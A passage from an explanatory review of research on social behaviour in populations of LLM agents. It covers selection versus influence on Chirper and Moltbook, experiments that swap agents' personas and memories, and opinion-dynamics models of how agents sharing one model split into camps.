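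To separate selection from influence, Hashemi and Macy measured how similar an agent was to other accounts at the time it followed them. On average, these accounts were 1.91 times as similar to the agent as accounts it did not follow. Hashemi and Macy describe agents as 1.91 times more likely to follow similar agents, but the figure is a ratio of similarities, not probabilities. A more serious possible problem is that their formula for the similarity of two agents has no date. If each agent's average includes posts from the whole year, the similarity "at the time of following" includes whatever the two agents learned from each other later.

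To test for influence, Hashemi and Macy tracked the similarity between connected agents as their connection aged. It rose about sixfold in a year. It also rose among 4,805 agents that had no persona prompt (Chirper calls this a "backstory"), so matching backstories can't explain the whole increase. Over the same period, agents' posts became less similar to their backstories.

However, unconnected pairs may also have grown more alike. Hashemi and Macy don't report a comparison with such pairs over time, and they found signs of a change across the whole site, where an AI-text detector identified posts on Chirper as AI-written with increasing confidence over the months. Hashemi and Macy describe their work as descriptive, not causal.

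A model that predicted an agent's political leaning from its backstory alone scored 64.2 out of 100 on a measure of accuracy. Adding the posts and opinions of the agent's neighbours raised the score to 69.2. The neighbours' data therefore adds information that the backstory lacks, but the gain could come from selection as easily as from influence.

The same data contain something close to political camps. Among agents with clear political views, 1,678 leaned liberal and 310 conservative, and links between the two groups were about a third as common as the groups' sizes would predict. But assortativity, a correlation that allows for how many links each agent has, was only 0.13, compared with 0.58 in a human network. The shortage of links between the groups and the low assortativity are compatible if the conservatives, 16% of these agents, had only about 5% of the link ends. In that case, conservatives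 had few links to either group, and the shortage was only partly due to agents preferring their own side.

### Changes in gendered expression

Fadaei and colleagues used a single trait to separate selection from influence more carefully. They kept about 20,000 English-language agents with at least 100 posts each and had GPT-4o mini rate a week of each agent's posts from 0 (stereotypically masculine) to 100 (stereotypically feminine). The ratings also depend on subject matter. In one example, posts about extreme sports and business meetings scored 20.

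Agents' scores varied a good deal from week to week, with no common trend over the year. Fadaei and colleagues take this as a sign that gender performance on Chirper is fluid. Some of the variation is probably noise, because each weekly score is based on only about five posts on average.

To measure homophily, they correlated the scores of followers with those of the accounts they followed. The correlation was positive every week. When they rewired the network at random but kept each agent's number of followers and followed accounts the same, the correlation fell to about zero. Homophily was therefore not a by-product of some agents having many links.

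To measure selection, they used a statistical model of which new follows appeared each week, accounting for the general rate of new follows and the tendency to follow back. In the first eight weeks, a one-standard-deviation difference between two agents' scores lowered the odds of a new follow by 17.5%. The effect then disappeared. In weeks 17 to 32, agents slightly preferred accounts with different scores, and near the end of the year they preferred similar ones again.

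For influence, the question is whether an agent's score moves towards the scores of those it follows. Fadaei and colleagues estimated:

change in agent's score = *a* × agent's score last week + *b* × average score of followed accounts last week + agent's usual tendency + effect of the week + error

The coefficient *b* measures influence. The term for the agent's usual tendency removes stable differences between agents, including any due to persona. The term for the week removes changes that affect all agents equally.

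An agent and the accounts it follows may still react to the same things at the same time. In a second version, the team therefore predicted the followed accounts' average from the accounts that those accounts followed, leaving out any that the agent also followed. This method, called instrumental variables, isolates influence only if the more distant accounts affect the agent solely through the accounts in between.

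The table gives both estimates of *b* in standard deviations. An asterisk marks those that are statistically significant.

| Weeks | Simple estimate | Estimate with instrument |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 0.03* | −0.07 |
| 9–16 | −0.02* | −0.79 |
| 17–24 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| 25–32 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 33–40 | 0.02* | 0.07* |
| 41–48 | 0.05* | 0.25* |
| 49–52 | 0.01 | 0.44 |

Fadaei and colleagues conclude that agents first chose similar company and later adjusted to it. The evidence for that order depends on the instrument, since the simple estimate was slightly higher in weeks 1 to 8 than in weeks 33 to 40. The instrument is open to doubt because a fashion can reach an agent, the accounts it follows and the accounts they follow at the same time. If the fashion spreads through only part of the network, the term for the week won't remove its effect.

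The effect is also small compared with agents' tendency to return to their own usual levels. In weeks 41 to 48, the coefficient on an agent's own previous score was about −0.8, so unusually high or low scores tended to reverse the following week. Random noise explains part of this reversal, but the pattern suggests that agents mostly fluctuated around their own usual levels and that the accounts they followed moved them a little.

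### Chirper's changing models

Neither Chirper study could check whether agents that followed each other ran on the same model. Fadaei and colleagues had no record of which model wrote which post, and Hashemi and Macy's analysis does not include the underlying model as a variable. The platform also changed its pool of models around July 2023, moving from OpenAI's GPT models to open-source ones. Even the general history of which models it used is uncertain. Fadaei and colleagues write in their appendix that Chirper mainly used Claude 3.7 during the study period, but Anthropic did not release that model until 2025, after their data end.

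A shared model could produce both apparent selection and apparent influence. Agents on the same model would write alike and might follow each other for that reason. If Chirper moved a group of connected agents to a new model, their style would change together, as if they had influenced one another. The regression removes the effect of a model that an agent keeps throughout, and of a switch that changes every agent equally in the same week. It can't remove the effect of a switch that is gradual or that changes some agents more than others.

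The known model switch happened during weeks 9 to 16, the same period in which the preference for similar accounts disappeared. Fadaei and colleagues attribute the disappearance to the network becoming denser, but the new models may have followed accounts for different reasons. The clearest signs of influence appeared about five months after the switch, so the switch is unlikely to explain them, though later changes in the pool could.

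### Why the two platforms look different

The results for the two platforms conflict less than they seem to, because the methods differ in how small an effect they can detect. Fadaei and colleagues had nearly 290,000 weekly scores, enough to detect an influence of 0.02 standard deviations. If there were an effect that small on Moltbook, a chart of the results would still look centred on zero. Fadaei and colleagues also measured a single trait, which can change while an agent keeps writing about the same subjects, whereas Li, Li and Zhou measured overall content.

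Time could matter just as much. On Chirper, the estimate with the instrument showed no clear influence until the eighth month. Moltbook reached that age in September 2026, long after its data end. Someone who studied Chirper for only 12 days, or even 100, might also have concluded that agents don't influence each other. Moltbook agents also had less time to be influenced. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.7% of those with at least five actions had stopped acting before the last two days of their 40-day study.

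The kind of contact also differs. A Chirper agent may repeatedly see posts from an account it follows, whereas the Moltbook comment test measures the effect of a single post that the agent may never see again.

Memory is a plausible explanation, but nobody has tested it on either platform. Chirper keeps a short summary of whether an agent's past encounters with another were positive or negative. The agent can use this summary when deciding how to respond, which could help it favour its friends. On Moltbook, memory depends on each owner's setup, and researchers disagree about how much there is. Li, Li and Zhou list Moltbook as having agent-level memory, while Zerhoudi and colleagues say that its agents keep no memory between sessions. Li, Li and Zhou also list Chirper as having no agent-level memory, but both Chirper studies describe one.

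Findings from the two platforms are more consistent on selection. New agents on Moltbook post where their writing already fits, and agents on Chirper have, for much of the time, followed accounts that already resemble them. The choice of accounts may not be entirely the agents' own, since Chirper gives each agent a short list of possible actions, usually drawn from recent activity. But on both sites, similar agents seem to end up together mainly because they were already alike, and any influence that appears is small and slow.

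## What happens when an agent's model, persona or memory is replaced?

Researchers who run their own agents can change the model, the persona prompt or the memory and keep everything else the same.

*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that ran 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook itself for a week. One agent had the default settings and ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four others had a different SOUL.md, four a different underlying model, and four a different rules file, which set how freely the agent acted and whether it kept its memory between sessions.

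Changing the persona made the largest difference. The average length of posts and comments ranged from 9 words for a terse "Oracle" to 261 for an "Explainer", compared with 92 to 216 across the five models and 66 to 93 across the rules and memory settings. A "Contrarian" persona used phrases of disagreement about three times as often as the default agent, while the four other models used them up to twice as often.

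This comparison favours personas, because Wilson and colleagues designed them to be as different as possible and told the Oracle to speak rarely. They also had only one agent per setting, so a single odd agent could look like an effect of the setting. Their results on memory are inconsistent. Of the two cautious agents, the one without memory posted in more submolts (11, against four), but of the two agents with more freedom, the one with memory did (eight, against five).

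Other experiments suggest that a persona changes how an agent writes more than what it decides. *ANIMASK* (2026) tested role-playing models with and without their personas, and found that a model often made the decision a persona called for even without the persona. One character's persona put her supremacy above any moral restraint, but she backed away from a forceful action, just as the model did without the persona. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), characters on the same model gave substantially the same advice but added different details. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) found no clear change in the range of activities that five Claude Code agents took up after SOUL.md was removed.

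An agent's underlying model affects how it behaves in a group, but the effect depends on the prompt. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (El Kandoussi, 2026) had language models plan a food-delivery app in a group chat and recorded how often each one did things like lead or agree. The models' behaviour profiles had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 in groups of different models and 0.85 in groups of copies of Llama 3.3. In mixed groups, removing the short prompt that gave each agent a name and listed the others raised the similarity from 0.56 to 0.89. Showing the agents each other's real model names instead of neutral labels raised it from 0.56 to 0.77.

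### The same world, ten times

Unlike these experiments, *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) tested which agents become attached to each other. Its fifty agents all ran on one Qwen model, but each had its own persona from a bank of synthetic characters and wrote its own memory. The agents could use a public feed, private messages and group workspaces. They had no task, and nobody told them whom to contact. The software woke an agent when a notification arrived or after 30 minutes without activity.

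Alisch and colleagues ran this world ten times, for about 70 hours each. Every run started with the same personas, schedules and empty memories, so the runs differed only because of randomness in the model's output and the timing changes it caused. A single run can't show whether two agents became partners because of something about them or by luck, but if they become partners in run after run, luck is a poor explanation.

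Alisch and colleagues counted two agents as in contact during an hour if, for example, one messaged the other, mentioned it or read its posts, and as a lasting pair after seven consecutive hours of contact. In every run, agents contacted many others at first and then narrowed their contacts to a few. A pair in brief contact had a 57% chance of having no contact in the next hour and a 4% chance of becoming a lasting pair. A lasting pair had an 81% chance of remaining one each hour. On average, 81 of the 1,225 possible pairs became lasting pairs, which is about three partners per agent.

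The wider network kept some community structure, with an average modularity of 0.43. Alisch and colleagues call this typical of human social networks, but they don't report the modularity of shuffled versions of the network, so it is hard to know how much of the structure would arise by chance. They also tested only whether the same pairs formed again, not whether the same communities did.

### Allowing for sociable agents

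Twenty-three pairs lasted in at least four of the ten runs. If every pair had the same 6.6% chance of lasting in each run, about 3.5 would have done so.

But this baseline is too low, because some agents are more sociable than others. If Ana and Ben each have 20 lasting partners in every run, they will often be partners with each other just because each has so many, even if they have no special tendency to pair up.

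Alisch and colleagues therefore built a second baseline that preserves each agent's number of partners. They took two lasting pairs from the same run, such as Ana–Ben and Cleo–Dan, and swapped partners to make Ana–Dan and Cleo–Ben. After many swaps in each run, they counted how many pairs appeared in several runs. They repeated this whole process 400 times and averaged the results.

| Runs in which a pair lasted | Actual pairs | Expected if all pairs are equally likely | Expected if agents keep their number of partners |
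|---|---|---|---|
| At least 2 | 174 | 167.9 | 188.8 |
| At least 3 | 56 | 29.5 | 53.3 |
| At least 4 | 23 | 3.5 | 12.2 |
| At least 5 | 6 | 0.3 | 2.2 |

Sociability explains much but not all of the repetition. Twenty-three pairs lasted in at least four runs, nearly twice the 12.2 expected from the second baseline, and the rewired networks rarely produced more than 18. But the excess is only about 11 pairs, while 544 different pairs lasted in at least one run, so most partnerships were not predictable from one run to the next.

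The repeated pairs may not reflect the agents' characters either. Every run had the same starting schedule, so some agents may have kept meeting early just because they woke at similar times.

### What predicted a lasting pair

Differences in agents' answers to personality tests did not predict which pairs lasted, and similarity between their persona texts had only a very weak effect.

The emotions and traits that agents expressed when they first met better predicted which pairs would last. Alisch and colleagues passed each message through other language models and used the models' internal activity to score it for 11 emotions and 241 traits. For each pair, they compared the two agents' scores during the first two hours of contact, after subtracting the average for all agents at that time. Each hour, 5.2 to 5.4% of pairs whose expression was both similar and unusually strong became lasting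 pairs, compared with 4.2% of all pairs in brief contact and 2.5 to 3.7% of pairs with dissimilar expression.

The advantage is modest, and the amount of early conversation predicts lasting pairs better. Alisch and colleagues fitted prediction models to nine runs and tested them on the tenth. They scored each model by how often it ranked a pair that lasted above one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. Similarity between personas scored 0.55, and expression at first contact scored 0.65. A model that used the amount and balance of early messages and the agents' earlier activity scored 0.75. Adding expression to the full set of other measures raised the score by only 0.001. Agents with matching moods may talk more and so stay in touch, or a lively exchange may make their moods match.

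### Swapping personas and memories

For the swap experiment, Alisch and colleagues ran another world with a 51st agent, whose persona was strongly authoritarian. The software saved each agent's persona, memory and conversation history at regular intervals, so the researchers could rebuild an agent outside the world and test it without affecting the run.

The researchers rebuilt twenty ordinary agents with their own personas but the authoritarian agent's memory. They also combined the authoritarian persona with each ordinary agent's memory from one of the original runs. All the rebuilt agents completed 40 tasks, which gave 105 measures of personality and behaviour. The researchers treated these measures as coordinates and calculated each agent's distance from the centre of the ordinary agents, on a scale where 0 is that centre and 1 is the farthest point the authoritarian agent reached.

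| Persona | Memory | Average distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.187 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0.604 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 0.567 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0.898 |

Ordinary agents start at 0.187 and the authoritarian agent averages 0.898, a gap of 0.711. Replacing only the memory moves an ordinary agent to 0.604, or 59% of the way across that gap, and replacing only the persona moves it to 0.567, or 53%. Memory had the larger effect in 15 of the 20 pairs. Alisch and colleagues say that either swap moves an agent about 60% of the way to its donor, which is roughly right if the distance runs from 0 to 1 rather than from 0.187 to 0.898.

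The two shares can add up to more than 100% (here, 112%) because each comes from a separate experiment that starts with an ordinary agent. The authoritarian persona and memory may each be enough to make an agent give the same harsh answer to a question, in which case adding the other changes nothing.

Distances also don't sum to the total when changes go in different directions. Suppose a new persona moves an agent 3 steps east and a new memory moves it 4 steps north. The agent ends up 5 steps from where it started. The persona's move is 60% of that distance and the memory's is 80%, which sums to 140% even though neither change affects the other.

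Distance from the centre is also an imperfect measure of how much an agent resembles the donor, because an agent could score 0.6 by becoming unusual in some other way. That seems unlikely here, since the swapped agents fall between the ordinary agents and the authoritarian one on a map of the main differences between agents.

### Memory carries traces of the persona

An agent that receives the authoritarian agent's memory also receives some of its persona, so the memory swap does not test the effect of interaction history alone. The authoritarian agent wrote that memory itself, and its persona influenced what it did, what it chose to record and how it described it. Alisch and colleagues give the example of an anxious agent, which would be more likely than a task-focused one to record that others had ignored it.

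A cleaner test would use one agent's memories from two runs. The persona would be the same in both, so any difference in behaviour after a swap would have to come from what happened in each run. The ten runs would provide suitable memories, but Alisch and colleagues don't report such a test.

All twenty recipients also shared one donor. With twenty recipients, the result is unlikely to depend on an odd one, but it might differ with another donor. This donor was about 14 standard deviations from the ordinary agents. A milder donor's memory might have less effect, and some personas might outweigh any memory. The swaps also used only one model.

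### When a partner follows the memory

Alisch and colleagues also returned swapped agents to a running world. In these tests they swapped the conversation history along with the memory, so agents received much more of each other's past.

By the end of its run, the authoritarian agent had stopped doing anything. When an ordinary agent received the authoritarian agent's memory and history but kept its own persona, it did nothing for the next 24 hours. Without the swap, it took 49 actions in that time. The reverse swap had a weaker effect. With the ordinary agent's memory and history, the authoritarian agent took four actions and sent no messages. Inactivity may be especially easy to transfer, since a long record of doing nothing gives a model a simple pattern to continue.

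A swap between two active agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn, is more informative about groups. Each had a lasting partner, and Leonard's was Mary. After Jacquelynn's account received Leonard's memory and history, it sent 1,148 messages to particular agents, compared with 53 without the swap. Of the 1,148 messages, 37% went to Leonard's former partners and 10% to Jacquelynn's.

Mary's behaviour changed too, although nobody had altered Mary. Without the swap, Mary sent 574 messages to Leonard's account. After it, Mary sent none to that account and 30 to Jacquelynn's. So the partnership partly moved with the memory and history, but it became much weaker. Leonard's account kept replying to Mary's posts because it still followed Mary on the platform after the swap.

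The researchers made only four live swaps of memory and history and two of personas, all in one world. On average, swapping memory and history moved an account about a third of the way towards the donor's circle of partners and almost all the way towards the donor's choice between private messages and public posts. Swapping personas barely affected that choice, but it changed how active the accounts were about as much as swapping memory and history did.

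### Other models and other personas

Most of the network's features varied little between the ten runs. Replacing the model or the set of personas changed them much more.

Agents with the same personas had an average of 39 lasting partners on Gemini 3.8 Flash and 23 on GLM-4.5-Air, compared with about three on Qwen. With so many partners, the Gemini and GLM agents had little chance to form small, exclusive circles. The Gemini figure may be too high, because reading another agent's posts counts as contact and the Gemini agents engaged only shallowly with the platforms. Alisch and colleagues ran one world with each of these models.

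Personas also affected how many lasting partners agents had. Agents on Qwen had about 13 when their personas came from Twin-2K-500, a collection that draws on survey answers from real people, and about five when they came from PersonaHub or Anthology. The platform could have a similar effect, since the original agents also formed more lasting pairs when they could use only the public feed.

Particular pairs tended to form again only with the original model and personas. Alisch and colleagues ran only five worlds for each of the other three sets of personas, too few to detect an effect of the original size. However, those agents repeated pairs less often than the baseline, so there is no sign that more data would reveal an effect.

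Llama 4 Scout provides a fairer test. In ten runs, its agents had the original personas and formed small circles of two or three partners. No pair lasted in four or more runs, although the baseline that allows for sociability predicted 1.9 such pairs. An effect as strong as Qwen's would have produced about 3.7, with only about a 2% chance of seeing none.

Matching emotional expression at first contact didn't predict lasting pairs on Scout either. In the first Scout world, pairs with similar and strong emotional expression became lasting pairs at 1.39 times the usual rate, which on its own would have looked like a successful replication. The average over all ten worlds was 1.04 times, close to no effect. The effect did appear with PersonaHub and Anthology, and in the single GLM world, but not with Twin-2K-500 or Gemini.

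### Do identical agents grow different?

The swap experiments began with agents that had different personas. Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024), in *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions*, asked whether agents that started almost identical would become different. They placed ten agents on a simulated grid, all running on a small Llama 2 model. The agents started with no personas or memories and differed only in name and position. At each of 100 steps, each agent sent a message to any agents nearby, wrote a summary of its situation as its new memory, and moved or stayed put.

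The agents' memories diverged, while messages from nearby agents became similar. Hashtags and imaginary features of the empty grid, such as caves and treasure, spread within these local groups. Takata and colleagues also gave the agents a Myers–Briggs test, which sorts people into 16 personality types. Nine of the ten agents had the same type at the start, but by the end the group included five types.

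Contact with others can't explain all of this change. One agent met others only in the first step, yet it ended with a type that no other agent had. When Takata and colleagues blocked all messages, agents still developed different types, though fewer. An agent that keeps rereading and rewriting its own summary can change without contact with others. The test also exaggerates small changes, because the agents began near the middle of most of its scales, where a few different answers can produce a new type.

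*Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), by the same team, again found that agents' messages became similar within groups while their memories stayed individual. All three researchers later helped run six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) report that these agents also became distinct individuals, but the researchers kept changing the software, so this is not a clean replication.

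In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) tested more carefully whether contact causes the change. In each run, eight copies of a Qwen model spent 30 rounds discussing how to divide a public budget. Half the copies received one private briefing and half received another. Before and after the discussion, all eight took a short personality questionnaire unrelated to budgets. A comparison group received the same briefings but had no discussion.

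The discussion changed the answers by an extra 0.92 points in total across five personality traits, or about 0.18 points per trait. A second budget problem gave almost the same result. But Zheng and colleagues also had agents write alone, with the same briefings and the same number of calls to the model. These agents' answers changed by an extra 0.69 and 0.71 points on the two problems, about three-quarters as much as with discussion. The difference could be due to chance.

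Zheng and colleagues' results also show that the agents changed, but this does not mean they grew apart. In all eight runs on the first problem, for example, the agents' average extraversion rose, and a group of copies can shift together like this without becoming more varied. When they repeated the comparison with five other models, including Llama 4 Scout, discussion increased the average change for each model, although they had only three runs per condition.

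### How much depends on history?

These results suggest that model and persona alone don't explain how agents form groups. They are still a reasonable explanation for topic clusters, since personas strongly affect how agents write and a model's defaults limit how far a persona can change its decisions. Interaction history seems to matter more for social ties. Similar personas hardly predicted which agents would become partners, and partnerships partly followed agents' memories and conversation histories when researchers swapped them.

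The repeated runs also support this. Every run began with empty memories, so any pair that formed repeatedly must have been partly due to the starting conditions, such as the personas, the model or the schedule, but most pairs didn't recur. The personas seem to have influenced how many partners an agent had, while events within each run had more influence on who those partners were. *Beyond Preset Identities* (2026) describes something similar in a simulated café, where two agents that had not previously interacted became the most frequent partners after a series of proposals and replies.

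History may matter less on Moltbook, where researchers found no general influence of agents on one another. Alisch and colleagues studied a population of fifty agents that could exchange private messages and whose memory software all worked the same way. A Moltbook agent meets thousands of strangers, rarely has a two-way exchange, and may keep few notes about any of them. Its memory could still strongly affect its behaviour, mostly by preserving its habits.

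A lasting pair is also much smaller than a faction, and Alisch and colleagues did not test whether partners treated outsiders worse. Their agents could not have divided by model, because every agent in a given world ran on the same one.

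## Can a population that runs on one model still split into camps?

Agents that all run on one model can split into camps, provided they start with different opinions and the model doesn't make them change their minds easily. The shared model can't put them on different sides, but it shapes how they all respond to arguments, which affects whether differences that came from their prompts fade or last. A camp here means a group of agents with similar opinions that differ clearly from those of another such group. Unlike members of a faction, members of a camp don't have to favour one another.

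### Three rules for changing an opinion

Long before language models existed, researchers used simple rules to describe how opinions spread. Each rule treats an opinion as a number, for example from −1 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly for), and updates it once per round.

In the model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, an agent averages the opinions around it:

*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ(*t*)

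Here *x*ᵢ(*t*) is agent *i*'s opinion in round *t*, and *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight agent *i* gives to agent *j*'s opinion. Each agent's weights add up to 1 and can include a weight for its own current opinion.

In 1990, Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added an attachment to the agent's first opinion:

*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *s*ᵢ Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ) *x*ᵢ(1)

The number *s*ᵢ is the agent's susceptibility to influence. At 1, the agent follows DeGroot's rule, and at 0 it never changes its mind.

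Under bounded confidence, a rule from the early 2000s, an agent listens only to opinions close to its own:

*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = average of all *x*ⱼ(*t*) that lie within a distance *r* of *x*ᵢ(*t*)

Suppose four agents start with opinions of −0.8, −0.6, 0.6 and 0.8. They can all read each other and give equal weight to everyone they listen to. The table shows their opinions after one round, with *s* = 0.5 for the Friedkin–Johnsen rule and *r* = 0.5 for bounded confidence.

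| Agent | Start | DeGroot | Friedkin–Johnsen | Bounded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.8 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| B | −0.6 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| D | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

These numbers stay the same in later rounds. DeGroot's rule produces complete agreement, the Friedkin–Johnsen rule halves the disagreement, and bounded confidence leaves two camps that no longer influence each other.

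Within each column, all four agents follow the same rule, so identical agents can stay divided if they start with different opinions. The result also depends on the rule's tolerance, *r*. If *r* were 1.5 instead of 0.5, the agents under bounded confidence would all agree after two rounds.

Nobody has written such a rule into a language model, so researchers can only let agents running on the model talk, record their opinions, and check which formula best predicts how those opinions change.

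### Llama agents move and Gemma agents stay

In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) built populations of 100 agents that all ran on one small model, either Llama 3.2 3B or Gemma 3 4B. The agents debated the Ship of Theseus, an old puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after its crew has gradually replaced every part. The division came only from the prompts, which told half the agents that they strongly agreed it was the same ship and the other half that they strongly disagreed.

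In each of 100 rounds, every agent heard an argument from a random neighbour and said whether it accepted, rejected or ignored the argument. Accepting moved the agent one step towards the neighbour on a seven-point scale, and rejecting moved it one step away. The researchers repeated this on five networks with different levels of homophily. At level 0, agents had links only to the other side, at 0.5 links did not depend on opinion, and at 1 agents had links only to their own side.

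Llama populations moved towards agreement with the statement, but more slowly when homophily was high. With homophily at 0 or 0.25, the shift came within about 20 rounds. At 0.5 and 0.75 it was slower and varied more between runs, and at 1 several opinions still coexisted at the end. Gemma populations stayed split almost exactly in half for all 100 rounds, whatever the network.

With Gemma, the division persisted, and the model favoured neither side. The prompt restated the agent's current opinion before each exchange, and arguments almost never changed that opinion. Two agents whose prompts stated opposite opinions could therefore keep disagreeing indefinitely, even though they ran on the same model.

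However, the scoring rules may exaggerate Gemma's steadiness. All the agents started at one end of the scale. An agent that rejects an opposing argument should move further from it, but these agents had no room to move, so rejecting an argument would look the same as ignoring it. If agents that rejected opposing arguments had started with moderate opinions, their opinions would have moved apart.

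The Llama agents' slow change at homophily 1 is also odd. Cau and colleagues describe these agents as talking only to like-minded agents, but under the published rules, two agents with the same opinion can't change each other's opinions. Either a few links between the sides remained, or the software didn't quite follow those rules.

Gemma's agents did change their opinions when the prompt also told them how opinions were distributed among their neighbours. At low homophily, the population shifted towards agreeing that the ship is the same. At level 0, agents on both sides saw only opponents, so social pressure was about equal in both directions, and the shift presumably reflects a bias in the model. The bias may be towards that view or just towards agreeing with statements. At level 1, the even split remained.

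A shared leaning can even help a small minority win. When 90 Llama agents strongly disagreed and ten strongly agreed, the population still moved towards agreement at homophily 0. On that network, though, the 90 had links only to the ten, so they heard only the minority view. Each minority agent also spoke about nine times as often as it listened, and the rules let a speaker change its mind only after a rejection.

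Cau and colleagues used one question, two small models and a single network for each level of homophily. Their results show that the choice of model can determine whether a division survives, but they don't show which models generally preserve divisions.

### Six models in the same debate

*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) compared six larger models. In each run, ten agents on one model discussed government subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds. Each agent had a one-sentence persona, such as a rural mechanic who doubts that electric cars are practical. After every round, each agent rated six statements, three for subsidies and three against, which gave an opinion score from −1 to 1. An agent that agreed with everything would score 0.

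The table shows the standard deviation of the final opinions, which measures how spread out they were. For comparison, an even split between −0.5 and 0.5 would score 0.5. The populations with ordinary personas started at 0.47. The last two columns are for a separate set of strongly committed personas, such as a climate scientist who considers subsidies a moral necessity.

| Model | Ordinary personas, hearing everyone | Ordinary personas, hearing chosen peers | Committed personas, with discussion | Committed personas, alone |
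|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.12 | not reported | not reported |

These differences appear even within model families. Sonnet 5 kept much more disagreement than Opus 5 or Sonnet 4.5, and GPT-4.1 kept much more than GPT-5.6 Sol.

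The persona matters as well as the model. Gemini agents with ordinary personas mostly converged, while those with committed personas stayed in two distinct camps. Opus 5 agents converged with either set of personas. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) reports a similar effect of prompts in simulated societies of 100 agents. On the same model, agents with very agreeable personas converged on most topics, while agents with very neurotic ones split into two lasting camps.

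Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues also had agents answer the survey repeatedly without hearing from one another. With ordinary personas, the spread of GPT-4.1's opinions grew from 0.47 to 0.60, so discussion had been keeping them closer together. The spread of Opus 5's opinions shrank to 0.14, about the same as with discussion. Its agents seem to have agreed because the model moved each of them separately towards the same view. This would be a one-agent version of the attractors in conversations between copies.

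Peer influence is easier to see in agents with committed personas. Without peers, every agent on all five models tested stayed on its assigned side. After discussion, only 60% of Opus 5's agents did, while a fifth crossed to the other side and the remaining fifth presumably ended exactly at the midpoint. GPT-4.1 and Gemini agents all kept their sides, and the GPT-4.1 agents that supported subsidies became more extreme, moving from 0.67 to 0.91 on average.

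The team then tested which formula best predicted the opinions of agents that had ordinary personas and heard everyone. The Friedkin–Johnsen rule was the best predictor in every run for GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. Sonnet 5 fitted a rule that pushes opinions towards the ends of the scale, and Gemini mostly fitted one that draws everyone towards a common point. No rule was clearly the best fit for Sonnet 4.5. Bounded confidence, the rule that produced two camps in the four-agent example, was not clearly the best fit for any model.

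The best-fitting formula is a poor guide to whether camps will last. The same formula fitted GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol best, but GPT-4.1 ended with nearly three times the spread of opinion. When the agents discussed a four-day working week, the best fit changed to the Friedkin–Johnsen rule for Sonnet 5 and to the rule that pushes opinions outwards for Gemini. The ranking of models by remaining disagreement was more stable, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between the two topics. But in longer runs with 20 agents, only GPT-4.1 agents still held clearly separate opinions.

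### When agents choose whom to hear

Agents that share a model can also stay in camps by choosing whom they listen to. In some of the runs by Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues, each agent read the others' statements, named the peers it took seriously, and from then on heard only from them. The researchers took the average difference in opinion between an agent and the peers it dropped, then subtracted the average difference between the agent and the peers it kept. A positive result means that agents kept the peers whose opinions were closer to their own.

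GPT-4.1 scored 0.49, Sonnet 5 scored 0.33 and Gemini scored 0.17, while the other three models scored about zero. GPT-4.1's agents therefore behaved somewhat as if they followed bounded confidence when they could choose whom to hear. Their opinions stayed further apart than when they heard everyone (0.44 compared with 0.34).

The near-zero scores are harder to interpret because agents in a population that has converged have no distant peers to drop, so a low score may result from agreement rather than cause it. When all agents started neutral, the score was only 0.002 and no camps formed. The researchers conclude that selective attention can maintain a disagreement but doesn't create one.

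In *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents* (Piao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), agents split into camps without being given personas. All 1,000 agents ran on ChatGPT. They started with a range of opinions about American party politics, gun control or abortion, and 40% were neutral. Each agent then chose whether to write to an existing contact or a new one, and tried to persuade them. The neutral share fell to 22.5% for party politics, 5.1% for abortion and 0.4% for gun control, as most agents moved into a left-leaning or right-leaning camp. Other models gave similar results.

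The choice of contacts was essential to the split. When Piao and colleagues used a random or fixed network instead, one camp took over almost the whole population. These results don't contradict those from the neutral start, because 60% of the ChatGPT agents had a leaning from the beginning.

The model itself affected the relative sizes of the camps. When two right-leaning agents talked, one sometimes switched to the left, but left-leaning agents in the same test never switched to the right. This made the left-leaning camp larger. The camps became about equal in size after Piao and colleagues had agents check that their messages and new opinions were consistent with their current position, and rewrite any that were not.

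They take this as evidence that interaction, not the model's bias, causes the split. But an instruction to stay consistent may also make agents more stubborn, which would help both camps survive. The original split, which occurred without that instruction, is therefore better evidence.

Agents also described members of their own camp more favourably than opponents, which makes these camps closer to factions than anything in the other opinion experiments. But an agent may speak well of anyone who shares its opinion, so it is unclear whether membership itself mattered.

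### How much disagreement does discussion remove?

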